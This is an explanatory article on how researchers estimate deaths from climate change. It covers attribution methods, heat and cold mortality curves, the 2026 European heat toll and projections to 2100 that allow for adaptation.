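# How many people will climate change kill? The estimates and the disputes over them

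## What counts as a death from climate change

By 2024, people had warmed the planet by about 1.3°C since the nineteenth century, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas (Climate Action Tracker, *Warming Projections Global Update*, 2026). Warming kills in several ways. Heat strains weak hearts and kidneys, floods and storms drown people, malaria spreads to places once too cool for it, and harvests fail where many families already eat too little. Some researchers also count deaths from the famines, wars and mass flight that a much hotter world might bring.

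Published estimates range from just over a hundred thousand deaths a year to several billion in total. The World Health Organization (WHO) published the best known of the low figures in 2014. *Adaptation Roadmap* (Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone, 2026), a report from the research group Climate Impact Lab, covers only deaths from heat and cold. Much larger totals come from the economist Daniel Bressler, from Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt, and from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body.

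| Source | Deaths | Period | Warming | Causes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Kopec and colleagues | about 130,000 a year | around 2050 | 2.1°C | Heat, minus avoided cold deaths |
| WHO | 250,000 a year | 2030–2050 | Medium emissions path | Mainly heat, undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea |
| Bressler | 83 million in all | to 2100 | about 4°C by 2100 | Mainly temperature |
| Pearce and Parncutt | 1 billion in all | about a century | 2°C | All |
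| Institute and Faculty of Actuaries | over 4 billion in all | by 2050 | 3°C or more by 2050 | All, including the breakdown of states |

Grover-Kopec and colleagues report a global rate of 1.4 additional deaths per 100,000 people, or roughly 130,000 deaths a year in a population of about 9.5 billion.

For scale, about 60 million people die each year from all causes. The WHO's 250,000 a year would be about 0.4% of that. A billion deaths over a century averages ten million a year, or one for every six deaths now. Four billion deaths by 2050 would equal about half the number of people alive today.

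### Excess deaths and the world without warming

Death certificates do not list climate change as a cause. A doctor writes heart failure, malaria or drowning, and even a certificate that lists heatstroke shows only that the day was hot. Researchers have to use statistics to estimate whether the day would have been as hot, and as deadly, without the greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere.

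Each figure in the table is therefore the number of deaths with warming minus the number in a counterfactual climate, meaning a modelled climate without human-caused warming, or with warming held at an earlier level. The difference is the number of excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected without the cause in question. This method can produce a total but can't identify which people died because of warming. For past years, researchers can count the actual deaths and need to model only the counterfactual, but for 2050 they must model both.

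The number of deaths attributed to climate change depends on the climate used for comparison. Grover-Kopec and colleagues compare 2050 with the average climate of 2001–2010, so their figure leaves out the effects of earlier warming, which a comparison with the pre-industrial climate would include.

For single events, too, only the deaths that would not have happened in a cooler climate count as deaths from warming. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the year's climate impacts, but Europe had deadly hot spells long before people changed the climate.

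Excess deaths also differ in how many years of life are lost. After some heatwaves, the number of deaths falls below normal for a few weeks, because the heat killed people who were already close to death. If a thousand people die ten days early, together they lose about 27 years of life. A small child who dies of undernutrition loses more than twice that. Most headline figures count deaths rather than years of life lost, so the thousand early deaths count for far more than the child's, even though the child loses more years.

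Everybody dies once, so warming can make people now alive die earlier, but over a long enough period it cannot raise the number of deaths among them. A long-run total such as 83 million is the sum of each year's excess deaths, and "premature deaths" is the more exact name for it.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The estimates differ partly because some give deaths per year and others give a total over many years. Twenty years at 250,000 deaths a year is the same as a total of five million. News reports often compare one source's yearly figure with another's total for a century, and that mismatch alone makes the second look about a hundred times worse.

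A larger difficulty is that warming also saves lives, because fewer people die of cold in milder winters. A gross figure counts only the added deaths, while a net figure subtracts the avoided ones. Net temperature deaths are therefore the added heat deaths minus the avoided cold deaths. This net figure can hide large differences between places. Grover-Kopec and colleagues project that by 2050 the death rate will rise by 68 per 100,000 in Niger and 51 in Pakistan, and fall by more than 70 in parts of Scandinavia. These changes largely cancel out, leaving a global average increase of 1.4. They also project a net increase in 301 large cities, totalling more than 100,000 additional deaths a year, which is not far below the net figure for the entire world.

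Both ways of counting are valid. The net figure is the right one for the change in the world's total deaths. But the people who survive because of a mild winter in Finland are different from those who die of heat in Niger, so anyone who wants to know how many people warming will kill has reason to ask for the gross figure too.

Estimates also differ in the causes they include. The lowest figure in the table covers temperature alone, so it excludes deaths from failed harvests and floods. Adding up separate estimates for each cause may count some deaths twice, because studies of temperature often use data on deaths from all causes, including disease.

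Most projections stop in 2100, although warming continues after that. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) finds that, on the path closest to current policies, the world doesn't pass 3°C until around 2110 and has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Nearly all published totals exclude deaths in those later decades.

At least for temperature, the estimates depend most on the assumed baseline death rate. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year and warming raises its toll by 10%, adding 100,000 deaths. If better medicine and higher incomes have cut the disease's toll to 300,000 by 2050, the same 10% adds 30,000. Higher incomes also let people buy protection such as air conditioning. Grover-Kopec and colleagues calculated their global figure twice for the same climate. With the income growth that economists project, they get the 1.4 additional deaths per 100,000,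 or about 130,000 deaths a year. With incomes frozen, they get 10.7, which would be about a million.

### The boundary with air pollution

Burning fossil fuels also kills people more directly, by releasing fine particles that lead to earlier deaths from heart disease, stroke and lung disease. Estimates put the toll at several million a year, many times the WHO's figure for warming. These deaths would occur even if carbon dioxide had no effect on temperature.

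Some totals combine deaths from climate change with deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. At five million a year, pollution deaths alone would pass 350 million by 2100, so if a claim says fossil fuels will kill hundreds of millions of people, almost all of those deaths may be from air pollution. Such a total is a fair estimate of how many lives ending fossil fuel use would save, but a misleading estimate of how many people climate change will kill.

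Deaths from air pollution and deaths from climate change need not rise and fall together. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, point out that in a future with high greenhouse gas emissions, the amount of air pollution still depends strongly on pollution controls. If a country fits filters to its coal plants, fewer people die from the smoke, but the plants continue to warm the climate. Wildfire smoke is also air pollution, but where warming makes fires larger, deaths from the extra smoke count as climate deaths because they would not have happened in a cooler climate.

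### The scenarios, and how much warming to expect

To project deaths, researchers need projections of emissions and of the size and wealth of the population. They use standard sets of these projections so they can compare results. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) describe greenhouse gases. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100 in watts per square metre, so RCP8.5, the highest, has 8.5. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe societies. SSP2, the "middle of the road", continues present trends. SSP1 is a world of sustainable development, SSP3 one of rivalry between regions, SSP4 one of deep inequality and SSP5 one of fast growth on fossil fuels. A label such as SSP5-8.5 combines a society with a level of heating.

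In 2026 modellers released a new set of seven scenarios, named after their emissions, for CMIP7, the seventh round of a project in which the world's climate modelling groups all run the same experiments. Hausfather ran them through a simple climate model, and the results for four of them are below. The other three start on one emissions path and later switch to steep cuts.

| New scenario | Policy | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) | Nearest older scenario |
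|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back present policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) | Between SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) | SSP2-4.5 |
| Low | Governments aim to stay below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) | SSP1-2.6 |
| Very low | Governments aim for 1.5°C with the least possible overshoot | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) | SSP1-1.9 |

The medium scenario crosses 2°C around 2050. Grover-Kopec and colleagues use a similar path, with 2.1°C in 2050 and about 3°C in 2100. Other recent assessments of current policies are similar or a little lower. The UN Environment Programme lowered its figure for 2100 from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the figure was again 2.8°C in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's figure is 2.7°C.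 The International Energy Agency has the lowest figure, at least 2.4°C in its latest outlook (Evans, *IEA*, 2026).

The choice among these paths makes little difference before mid-century. The lowest path that the UN Environment Programme still considers possible peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That is only a few tenths of a degree below the current-policy path in 2050. Disputes about deaths in the next few decades are therefore mostly about how many people a given amount of warming kills. By 2100 the paths differ by more than a degree, so the choice among them matters a great deal.

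### The dispute over RCP8.5

Many studies of climate damage, including studies of deaths, used RCP8.5 or its successor SSP5-8.5, often to represent a world that takes no further climate action. In SSP5-8.5, carbon dioxide emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100, roughly three times the present level, and warming reaches 4.7°C. Since at least 2017, critics have questioned whether emissions would get that high. Van Vuuren and colleagues now write that emissions at that level "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and recent emissions trends.

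It is less clear how much of the change reflects real progress. Hausfather estimates that progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C between SSP5-8.5 and the current-policy path. The rest is there because the old scenario was never a likely future. The change soon became political. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, recounts that the US president took it as an admission that UN projections had been wrong. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) goes further than most and counts SSP3-7.0 among the scenarios that the modellers declared implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues use that word for the emission levels of SSP5-8.5. Still, SSP3-7.0 reaches 3.7°C in Hausfather's model, which is also above the new high scenario.

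A death toll for 2100 based on RCP8.5 is therefore a poor guide to the central case. It can still be useful for studying an extreme case, because the climate may respond to emissions more strongly than expected. Even under the new high-emissions scenario, warming could exceed 4°C by 2100, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*.

Lower emissions also don't reduce the death toll in proportion. SSP5 describes a rich world in which most people could afford to protect themselves from heat, but the new high scenario is based on SSP3, in which countries find it much harder to adapt. The updated SSP2 has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than the original, and income per person in most of the pathways is 10–25% lower than before. With more people and less money to protect them, there would probably be more deaths at the same temperature.

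Van Vuuren and colleagues state that all of their scenarios leave out the impacts of climate change, which matters particularly for the catastrophic estimates. Populations and economies develop as if warming did no damage, and other researchers work out the damage afterwards. The older pathways are designed the same way, including the one that supplies the income growth in the calculation by Grover-Kopec and colleagues. If warming slowed that growth, fewer people could afford protection and more would die.

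The modellers assign no probabilities to their scenarios, so each author decides how much weight to give the extremes. A central estimate is the result in the middle of the range, or the one that follows from the most ordinary assumptions. Expected deaths are the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so even a small chance of billions of deaths can raise the expected number far above the central estimate.

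## How heat deaths are counted and attributed to warming

Death certificates capture only a small part of the harm from heat. A doctor may record a heart attack that began on a sweltering night only as a heart attack (Fortune, 2026). After a US heatwave in July 2026, public health data showed 29 deaths from "heat-related illnesses" in New Jersey and three in New York, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

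Many health agencies in Europe compare the number of deaths in a hot week with the usual number. Germany's statistics office recorded 23,932 deaths in the week of 22–28 June 2026, against an average of 18,179 in the same week of 2022–2025, which makes 5,753 excess deaths. This method is quick, but it can't separate the effect of heat from anything else that raised deaths that week. To estimate how many people would have died in a cooler climate, researchers also need a formula that links temperature to deaths.

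### Fitting the curve

Researchers start with a long daily record of deaths and temperatures in one place. Huber, Breitner-Busch and colleagues (2025), in *Improvements in life expectancy mask rising trends in heat-related excess mortality*, analyzed records of almost 1.5 million deaths in Germany's 15 largest cities, covering June to September of each year from 1993 to 2022. They included all deaths, whatever cause the certificates listed, because they needed to know only whether more people died on hot days than on otherwise similar cooler days.

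Deaths also vary with the season and the day of the week, and they drift over the years as a population grows and ages. A typical model separates these influences:

log(expected deaths today) = constant + effect of today's and recent days' temperatures + season and long-term trend + day of the week

The model's temperature term can be nonlinear, so the tenth degree of heat may do more harm than the first. Heat on Monday may also kill someone on Thursday, so the model estimates an effect for each day after the heat and adds them up.

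The result is an exposure-response curve, the estimated relation between daily temperature and the risk of death in a place. In most places the curve is U-shaped, with a higher risk in both cold and heat. The temperature at which the population's risk is lowest is called the minimum-mortality temperature. In France this is a daily maximum of about 20°C. The relative risk (RR) at any other temperature is the risk of death there divided by the risk at the minimum-mortality temperature.

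From the relative risk, researchers calculate the attributable fraction, which is the share of deaths that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Researchers multiply this fraction by the day's deaths to get the number due to heat, then add up these numbers for all the hot days to get the summer's total.

To find how many of the deaths are due to warming, researchers repeat the calculation with the same curve but use temperatures from a counterfactual climate without that warming. Huber and colleagues removed the long-term trend that follows the rise in global temperature from each city's record and left the day-to-day weather unchanged. This made the average summer 1.72°C cooler. Other teams take their counterfactual temperatures from climate models.

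### A worked example

Suppose a city has 80 deaths on a day at its safest temperature. On a hot day, the relative risk of death is 1.25. Without warming, that day would have been cooler and the relative risk 1.10.

| | With warming | Without warming |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the safest temperature | 80 | 80 |
| Relative risk | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Deaths on the day | 100 | 88 |
| Deaths due to heat | 20 | 8 |

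With warming, the attributable fraction is 0.25/1.25, or 20%, so heat causes 20 of the 100 deaths. Without warming, heat would cause 8, so warming causes the other 12. That is 60% of the heat deaths but 12% of all deaths that day, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. Huber and colleagues attribute 53.6% of heat deaths in the German cities to climate change. Those deaths make up 1.92% of all deaths between June and September, or about 950 deaths a year.

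Warming can account for a large share of heat deaths because only the degrees above the safest temperature add to them. Suppose each of those degrees raises deaths by 2% and warming has added 2.5°C. On a day 4°C above the safest temperature, heat raises deaths by 8%. Without warming, the day would be only 1.5°C above it and deaths would rise by 3%, so warming accounts for five-eighths of the heat deaths. On a day 10°C above it, heat raises deaths by 20%, compared with 15% without warming. Warming causes as many deaths as on the milder day, but they make up only a quarter of the heat deaths.

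Real curves of deaths against temperature often steepen as it gets hotter, so warming usually kills more people on hotter days, but the share of heat deaths due to warming still tends to fall. In the UK, researchers attributed 59% of heat deaths in a May 2026 heatwave to climate change, and 38% in a much deadlier one in June. Carbon Brief cites an estimate of only 11–15% for British Columbia's extreme 2021 heatwave. A low percentage may therefore mean that the heat was exceptional, and warming can still have caused many deaths.

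### The global toll

The Lancet Countdown, a yearly report on climate and health led by University College London, gives the most prominent global figure. Its latest estimate, in *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality* (Killick, 2026), is that heat killed 710,000 people in 2023, the most in a series that starts in 2006, and that climate change accounts for 71.5% of those deaths, or about 508,000.

The study used a mortality database covering 129 countries to estimate how the curve varies from place to place, then predicted a curve for every country. It combined these curves with yearly death totals from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD), a project that estimates deaths by cause worldwide. It then repeated the calculation with temperatures from a climate without human-caused warming.

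The 508,000 is far above the about 130,000 a year that Grover-Kopec and colleagues project for around 2050, but the two can't be compared directly. The 508,000 is a gross figure, and it covers all human-caused warming, not just warming since 2001–2010.

The Lancet Countdown first published a global total in 2025, after methods and access to death records had improved, according to NDTV. That edition put heat deaths at 546,000 a year, a figure that covers all heat deaths, including those that would have happened without warming. The full headline of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Annual heat-related deaths surge to 546 000 in the last decade* (2025) ends "due to climate change", which could lead readers to think that warming caused all of them.

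The 30% difference between the two editions' totals is also not a reliable measure of how much heat deaths rose, because the 546,000 is an average for 2012–2021, while the 710,000 is for a single record year, when the world was warmer and had more old people. The researchers also switched to a new model, so the two totals alone can't show how much of the difference is real. The trend within one edition is a better guide. In the 2026 edition, heat deaths were nearly 36% higher in the years after 2015 than in the decade before, according to Global Issues' *Record heat-related deaths in 2023, WHO-partnered report finds* (2026). Some of that rise may come from population growth and ageing.

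SEforALL, an international organisation that works on energy access, lists the 2025 figure alongside two other global totals. The table also includes the new total.

| Estimate | Heat deaths a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet Countdown 2026 | 710,000 | 2023 |
| Lancet Countdown 2025 | 546,000 | Average for 2012–2021 |
| Global Burden of Disease | 539,246 | 2023 edition |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 490,000 | Average for 2000–2019 |

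The estimates differ partly because they cover different years. The average by Zhao and colleagues goes back to 2000, when the world was cooler and had fewer people.

The curves also come from different data. The GBD team used 64.9 million death records from only nine countries, five of them in Latin America and none in Europe, while the new Lancet Countdown database covers 129 countries. The 2025 Lancet Countdown model used both temperature and humidity, and deaths broken down by cause.

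Researchers must also decide which days count as hot. If they count every day above the minimum-mortality temperature, the total includes many warm days that each add a few deaths. A higher threshold excludes those days.

Both editions of the Lancet Countdown take their underlying death totals from the GBD, so the totals in the table are not fully independent. An error in the GBD data would affect three of the four rows.

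In *Mapping the global health burden of climate-sensitive exposures*, Corvetto, Simion and colleagues (2026) reviewed 199 studies of deaths and illness from heat, extreme weather and air pollution. Pooling the comparable studies of heat, they found that it caused 1.18% of all deaths. That would be about 710,000 of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. The match with the Lancet Countdown's estimate is partly luck, since the studies cover different years and come mostly from richer countries, but as a rough check it suggests that the total is about the right size.

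### The summer of 2026 in Europe

Western Europe had its hottest summer on record in 2026. Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimate in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* that heat killed 50,391 people in 854 cities between June and August (95% confidence interval 46,026 to 53,878). They attribute 32,619 of these deaths, or 65%, to human-caused warming, though that figure is less certain, with an interval of 26,078 to 38,237. The other 17,800 or so people would have died of heat without it, so counting all 50,000 deaths as climate impacts overstates the effect of warming by about half.

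The previous record for the same cities was 29,480 deaths, in 2022. Barnes, Konstantinoudis and colleagues (2026) report in *Near-real-time attribution of mortality to extreme heat* that 24,404 people died in the summer of 2025, with almost 70% of the deaths due to warming. In 2026 the toll was twice as high, but the share due to warming was slightly lower. Almost a third of the 2026 deaths fell between 17 June and 1 July, when the cities were on average 5.3°C hotter than normal for the time of year. Warming caused only 57% of the deaths in that fortnight, because those days would have been dangerously hot even in a pre-industrial climate. Estonia had a fairly cool summer and few heat deaths, but warming caused 81% of them.

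The team fitted curves to daily deaths from 2000 to 2019 in more than 230 of the 854 cities, separately for five age groups, according to the Urban Journalism Network's *The most dangerously hot summer that Europe has experienced*. They then used location, population density and social and economic conditions to predict curves for the remaining cities.

The cities have 173 million residents, about 40% of the population of the 30 countries in the study. The researchers give a total only for the cities. Dividing that total, 50,391, by 0.4 would give about 126,000 deaths for the whole region, but this assumes the same death rate outside the cities. The rate may differ because paved surfaces and waste heat make cities hotter than the surrounding countryside, sometimes by several degrees. The curves also describe city residents, and rural people may be older, live in different houses or be further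 from a hospital.

Estimates for earlier summers give some idea of how far whole-country totals exceed the city figures. Researchers at the Barcelona Institute for Global Health (ISGlobal) put heat deaths in 32 countries at 67,900 in 2022, 2.3 times the city figure for that year, according to Reuters' *Europe had over 62,700 heat-related deaths in 2024, report finds* (2025). For 2003, the usual estimate for Europe is about 70,000 deaths, 2.5 times the 28,000 that Beament (2026), in *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves*, gives for the cities. Similar ratios in 2026 would mean well over 100,000 deaths, but this is only a guess, because the ISGlobal figure also includes September and the ratio will change with where the heat occurs.

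The city total leaves out May as well. Barnes and colleagues find another 1,508 heat deaths in the last eleven days of that month.

### Modelled deaths and recorded deaths

The total of 710,000 comes from a model, and many sceptics object that nobody counted these deaths. *Our Health is Suffering Because of Global Warming, Say Lancet* (2026), a post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, dismisses the figure as "not based on actual data, but junk models". But researchers fit the model's curves to recorded deaths, and they can test the accuracy of the results wherever death registration is good.

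In July 2026 researchers at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the Met Office used models to estimate that the May and June heatwaves had killed about 2,700 people in England and Wales. Oxford academics replied in a blog post that no such number appeared in the national death statistics, and added, "Models explore possibilities; surveillance tells us what happened." At the end of the month the UK Health Security Agency published its own analysis of recorded deaths, which gave a figure of 2,877.

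Readers can also use Carbon Brief's list of estimates for the summer to compare figures for Germany, where the Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency, modelled the same week that the statistics office covered.

| Heatwave | Modelled heat deaths | Recorded excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 22–28 June | 5,120 | 5,753 |
| England and Wales, May | 553 (3 days) | 753 (4 days, England only) |
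| England and Wales, June | 2,183 (6 days) | 2,124 (8 days, England only) |

The German estimates are the fairest comparison because they cover the same country and the same seven days. The modelled figure is 11% lower. The British totals are even closer, but the May figures differ by more than a quarter, and the areas and dates don't quite match. Garyfallos Konstantinoudis, who worked on both the British and the European estimates, said the team's results mostly agreed with those of government agencies, according to ABC News' *Climate change blamed for two-thirds of heat deaths in Europe* (2026).

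Estimates of excess deaths also depend on assumptions, because someone has to choose how many deaths count as normal. If the baseline years had hot spells in the same week, the method undercounts heat deaths. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO first put Germany's excess deaths at 195,000 over two years. After statisticians criticised the assumptions behind the baseline, it cut the figure to 122,000 and later to 102,000.

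The curve may also be out of date. Barnes and colleagues use curves from 2000–2019, and the Lancet Countdown assumes the curves don't change. If people have become better at coping with heat since then, both totals are too high. Killick acknowledges this for the Lancet Countdown.

In Germany, at least, the relative risk of death on very hot days fell between 1993 and 2022, according to Huber and colleagues, who fitted new curves for each five-year period. As a result, the share of summer deaths due to heat fell slightly in most of the cities they studied, even though summers became hotter. The risk fell as life expectancy rose, which suggests that better general health and medical care protected people, perhaps more than any measure aimed at heat. They calculate that the share of deaths due to heat would have risen without the gains in life expectancy.

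These changes in risk have much less effect on the percentage of heat deaths due to warming. Huber and colleagues got nearly the same percentage with and without the gains in life expectancy, because a flatter curve reduces heat deaths in both climates.

For Europe, the number of heat deaths is better established than the share due to warming, which death records cannot confirm because nobody can observe a world without warming. An earlier study of German cities attributed 28.5% of heat deaths to climate change, about half of the 53.6% that Huber and colleagues found. The earlier study used climate models to estimate temperatures without warming, and these models tend to underestimate recent warming in Europe. Huber and colleagues worked from observed temperatures. Barnes and colleagues also warn that the share they attribute to warming probably depends on the attribution model.

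### Deaths brought forward by days

Another objection is that heat mostly kills people who were about to die anyway, as the dip in deaths after some heatwaves suggests. Epidemiologists call this mortality displacement, or "harvesting".

A model that includes delayed effects can account for some of the deaths that heat only brings forward. For example, a heatwave might cause 100 extra deaths in three days, followed by 30 fewer deaths than usual over the next two weeks, because 30 people who would have died in those weeks had already died in the heat. A model that follows the effect of heat for only three days counts 100 deaths, while one that follows it for three weeks subtracts the later dip and counts 70. The three-week model therefore excludes deaths brought forward by less than three weeks, but it still counts a death brought forward by three months in full.

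A comparison for a single hot week, like Germany's, ends before most of the dip and would count all 100. So a match between modelled deaths and excess deaths in such a week shows about how many people heat killed, but not how much longer they would otherwise have lived.

The ages of the dead give some indication of how much longer they might have lived. Of the 50,391 deaths in the 2026 study, 22,502 were of people aged 85 or older. Europeans who reach 85 live for about another six years on average, although those who die of heat are probably frailer than most. About 6,000 of the dead were under 65, including 833 between 20 and 44.

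If, as an extreme case, everyone over 85 had died only ten days early, together they would have lost about 600 years of life. The 833 younger adults would have lost close to 40,000 years if they would otherwise have lived to a normal age. Many of them were probably already ill, so the real figure would be lower, but still far more than 600. Displacement is a good reason to report years of life lost alongside deaths, but it doesn't show that the heat deaths are a statistical artifact.

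### Hot, poor countries with few records

The checks against recorded deaths come from rich countries with reliable death records. Many of the estimated 710,000 deaths are in countries where no such check is possible, and the sceptics have a stronger case there.

Corvetto and colleagues found that over half of the studies in their review covered China. When each country in each study was counted separately, there were 315 results for high-income countries and 54 for low-income ones. South Asia, with about a quarter of the world's people and some of its worst heat, had only 20. Nearly all the studies used hospital records or other administrative data, which miss people who rarely see a doctor.

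For a country without daily death records, researchers predict the curve relating temperature to deaths. They measure how the curve varies among monitored places with factors such as average temperature, income and the age of the population, then apply that pattern to the unmonitored country. This works well enough for a Spanish town similar to fifty monitored ones. But Niger is hotter and poorer than almost anywhere with good records, so a prediction for Niger assumes that the pattern continues beyond the range of the data.

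A model based mostly on richer places could overstate or understate heat deaths in hotter, poorer ones. It could overstate them because people in hot places are used to heat, and their minimum-mortality temperature is usually higher. These populations are also young, while heat mainly kills the old. But the model could understate deaths because more people work outdoors, few have air conditioning, and a person who collapses may be hours from a clinic.

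SEforALL believes the estimate of 546,000 heat deaths is too low because such deaths often go unreported in the regions with the largest toll, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Chilling prospects 2026 identifies countries at high risk for rising heat-related mortality*. The estimate may be too low, but this is a weak reason to think so. The global models don't count death certificates that mention heat, so their results change little when doctors fail to record it. The larger problem is that many deaths are never registered. Without those records, researchers can't fit a local curve relating temperature to deaths, and they have to rely on estimates even for the total number of deaths. This makes the result more uncertain but doesn't show that it is too low.

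The new Lancet Countdown model reduces this problem by using data from 129 countries, but about 65 countries still have none. The confidence intervals around the global totals can't fully reflect this gap, because they cover only the uncertainty within a model, not the chance that it fails where nobody has tested it.

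## Projections of heat and cold deaths to 2050 and 2100

Cold kills many more people than heat does today. Zhao and colleagues estimated about 490,000 heat deaths and 4.6 million cold deaths a year for 2000–2019. *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change* (Masselot, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar ratio for Europe, about ten cold deaths for each heat death. Warming brings fewer cold days, so these ratios suggest that it could prevent more deaths than it causes.

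The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg has argued for years that public debate ignores the fall in cold deaths. In 2021 he used the figures of Zhao and colleagues to calculate that the world had 116,000 more heat deaths and 283,000 fewer cold deaths a year than in 2000. He concluded that warming was saving about 166,000 lives a year. He also argues that cheap energy protects people better than emission cuts would, because it lets them heat and cool their homes.

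Lomborg is right that a full count has to include deaths from cold. But he attributes the whole change in the share of deaths due to heat and cold to warming. Over the same twenty years, many people moved into better housing, got better medical care or could afford more heating, all of which reduce deaths from cold. To isolate the effect of warming, he would have to compare the real climate with one that hadn't warmed and keep everything else the same. The large number of cold deaths today is also weak evidence of how further warming will affect deaths.

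### Why the ratio does not decide the net effect

Researchers count every day below the minimum-mortality temperature as cold, including many cool days in spring and autumn. By that definition, most places have far more cold days than hot ones, which is the main reason total cold deaths are so high. The effect of one more degree of warming depends on how steeply the risk of death rises on each side of the minimum-mortality temperature.

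Suppose a city has 100 deaths on a day at its safest temperature. Each degree below that adds 0.5 deaths a day, and each degree above it adds 3. The city is colder than its safest temperature on 300 days of the year, by 12°C on average, and hotter on the other 65, by 1°C on average. The first degree of warming brings 20 of the colder days up to the safest temperature, and the second raises them above it.

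| | Today | 1°C warmer | 2°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold deaths a year | 1,800 | 1,650 | 1,510 |
| Heat deaths a year | 195 | 390 | 645 |
| Total | 1,995 | 2,040 | 2,155 |

Cold now kills nine times as many people as heat in this city, but warming still raises total deaths, and the second degree adds more deaths than the first. If each degree of heat added only 2 deaths a day, the first degree of warming would prevent 150 cold deaths and cause 130 heat deaths, a net reduction of 20. A small change in how steeply deaths rise with heat can therefore determine whether warming raises or lowers the total.

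Masselot and colleagues point out that in most European cities, deaths rise more steeply with heat than with cold. *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2020) finds the same pattern in a much wider set of countries. Among people over 64, one day at 35°C causes 4.7 more deaths per 100,000 than a day at 20°C. A day at −5°C causes 3.4 more, although it is ten degrees further from 20°C.

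### How much winter mortality is due to cold

More people die in winter almost everywhere outside the tropics, but winter also brings influenza, less sunlight and more time indoors with other people. Warming may not change these much. In *Winter season mortality* (2015), Kinney and colleagues compared 36 cities in the United States and three in France, and found that the winter rise in deaths was no smaller in warm cities than in cold ones. They concluded that temperature is not the main cause of the rise and that models with weak controls for the season overestimate deaths from cold. If so, milder winters will prevent fewer deaths than most projections suggest, and the net effect of warming will be worse than projected.

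The comparison between cities isn't decisive, because people in warm places often live in houses that hold little heat. A mild winter in a badly heated flat may be more dangerous than a hard winter in a warm house. Masselot and colleagues project that by the early 2050s warming will prevent 59 cold deaths per 100,000 people in Portugal and only 19 in Finland.

Carleton and colleagues handle influenza differently, by comparing counties within the same country and year, so a flu epidemic that raises deaths across the whole country doesn't count as an effect of cold. They still find a substantial effect of cold on older people. Cold therefore probably causes many winter deaths, though a local outbreak that coincides with a cold spell could still inflate the estimate.

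### A model with curves that change

The hardest part of projecting deaths to 2100 is estimating how people will adapt as the climate changes. Houston and Seattle have similar incomes, but Carleton and colleagues estimate that a 30°C day raises the death rate of older people about 15 times as much in Seattle as in Houston. Houston has about 26 such days a year, while Seattle has almost none. When researchers last compared the two cities, all homes in Houston had air conditioning, but only 27% of homes in Seattle did. If Seattle's climate becomes more like Houston's, its residents will probably protect themselves as people in Houston do.

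To estimate this effect worldwide, Carleton and colleagues collected death records from 40 countries with 38% of the world's population. The records give yearly death rates, mostly for areas the size of a county, for three age groups: under 5, 5 to 64, and over 64. Their model has roughly this form:

death rate in a county and year = effect of that year's daily temperatures + the county's usual rate + anything that affected the whole country that year

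The effect of temperature on deaths follows a flexible curve whose shape depends on the county's average temperature and income per person. The curve is flatter in richer places and, for heat, in hotter ones. A 35°C day causes 7.9 fewer deaths per 100,000 older people in the hottest third of the sample than in the coldest third, and 5.0 fewer in the richest third than in the poorest.

Using yearly death records helps the model leave out most deaths that heat brings forward by only a few weeks or months. If heat kills someone in July who would otherwise have died in September, the yearly total stays the same.

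The team then divided the world into 24,378 regions and predicted a curve for each from its income and average temperature. It estimated that a 35°C day kills about 50% more older people per 100,000 in places without death records than in places with them, mainly because the places without records are poorer. The curves flatten in future years as incomes grow and the local climate warms.

### From 221 deaths per 100,000 to 73

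The best-known projection combines the high emissions of RCP8.5 with the slow economic growth of SSP3. In it, warming after 2001–2010 adds 73 deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, net of avoided cold deaths. With the more than 12 billion people SSP3 projects by then, this would be about nine million deaths a year.

Carleton and colleagues calculated the toll in three steps. They first kept every curve at its present shape, then let incomes grow, and finally also let people adjust to a hotter climate. The last two steps add forms of adaptation, meaning changes that reduce the harm from a given climate.

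| Added deaths per 100,000 in 2100 | No adaptation | With income growth | With income growth and adjustment to the climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 221 | 104 | 73 |
| Pakistan | 589 | 427 | 322 |
| Bangladesh | 383 | 293 | 214 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 233 | 155 | 121 |
| India | 334 | 86 | 61 |
| China | 112 | 30 | 1 |
| United States | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Europe | −14 | −21 | −96 |

If the model is right, an estimate that ignores adaptation is therefore about three times too high. Higher incomes account for most of the adaptation. In the model, the harm a 35°C day does to older people falls by about three-quarters between 2015 and 2100, and income growth explains 77% of that fall.

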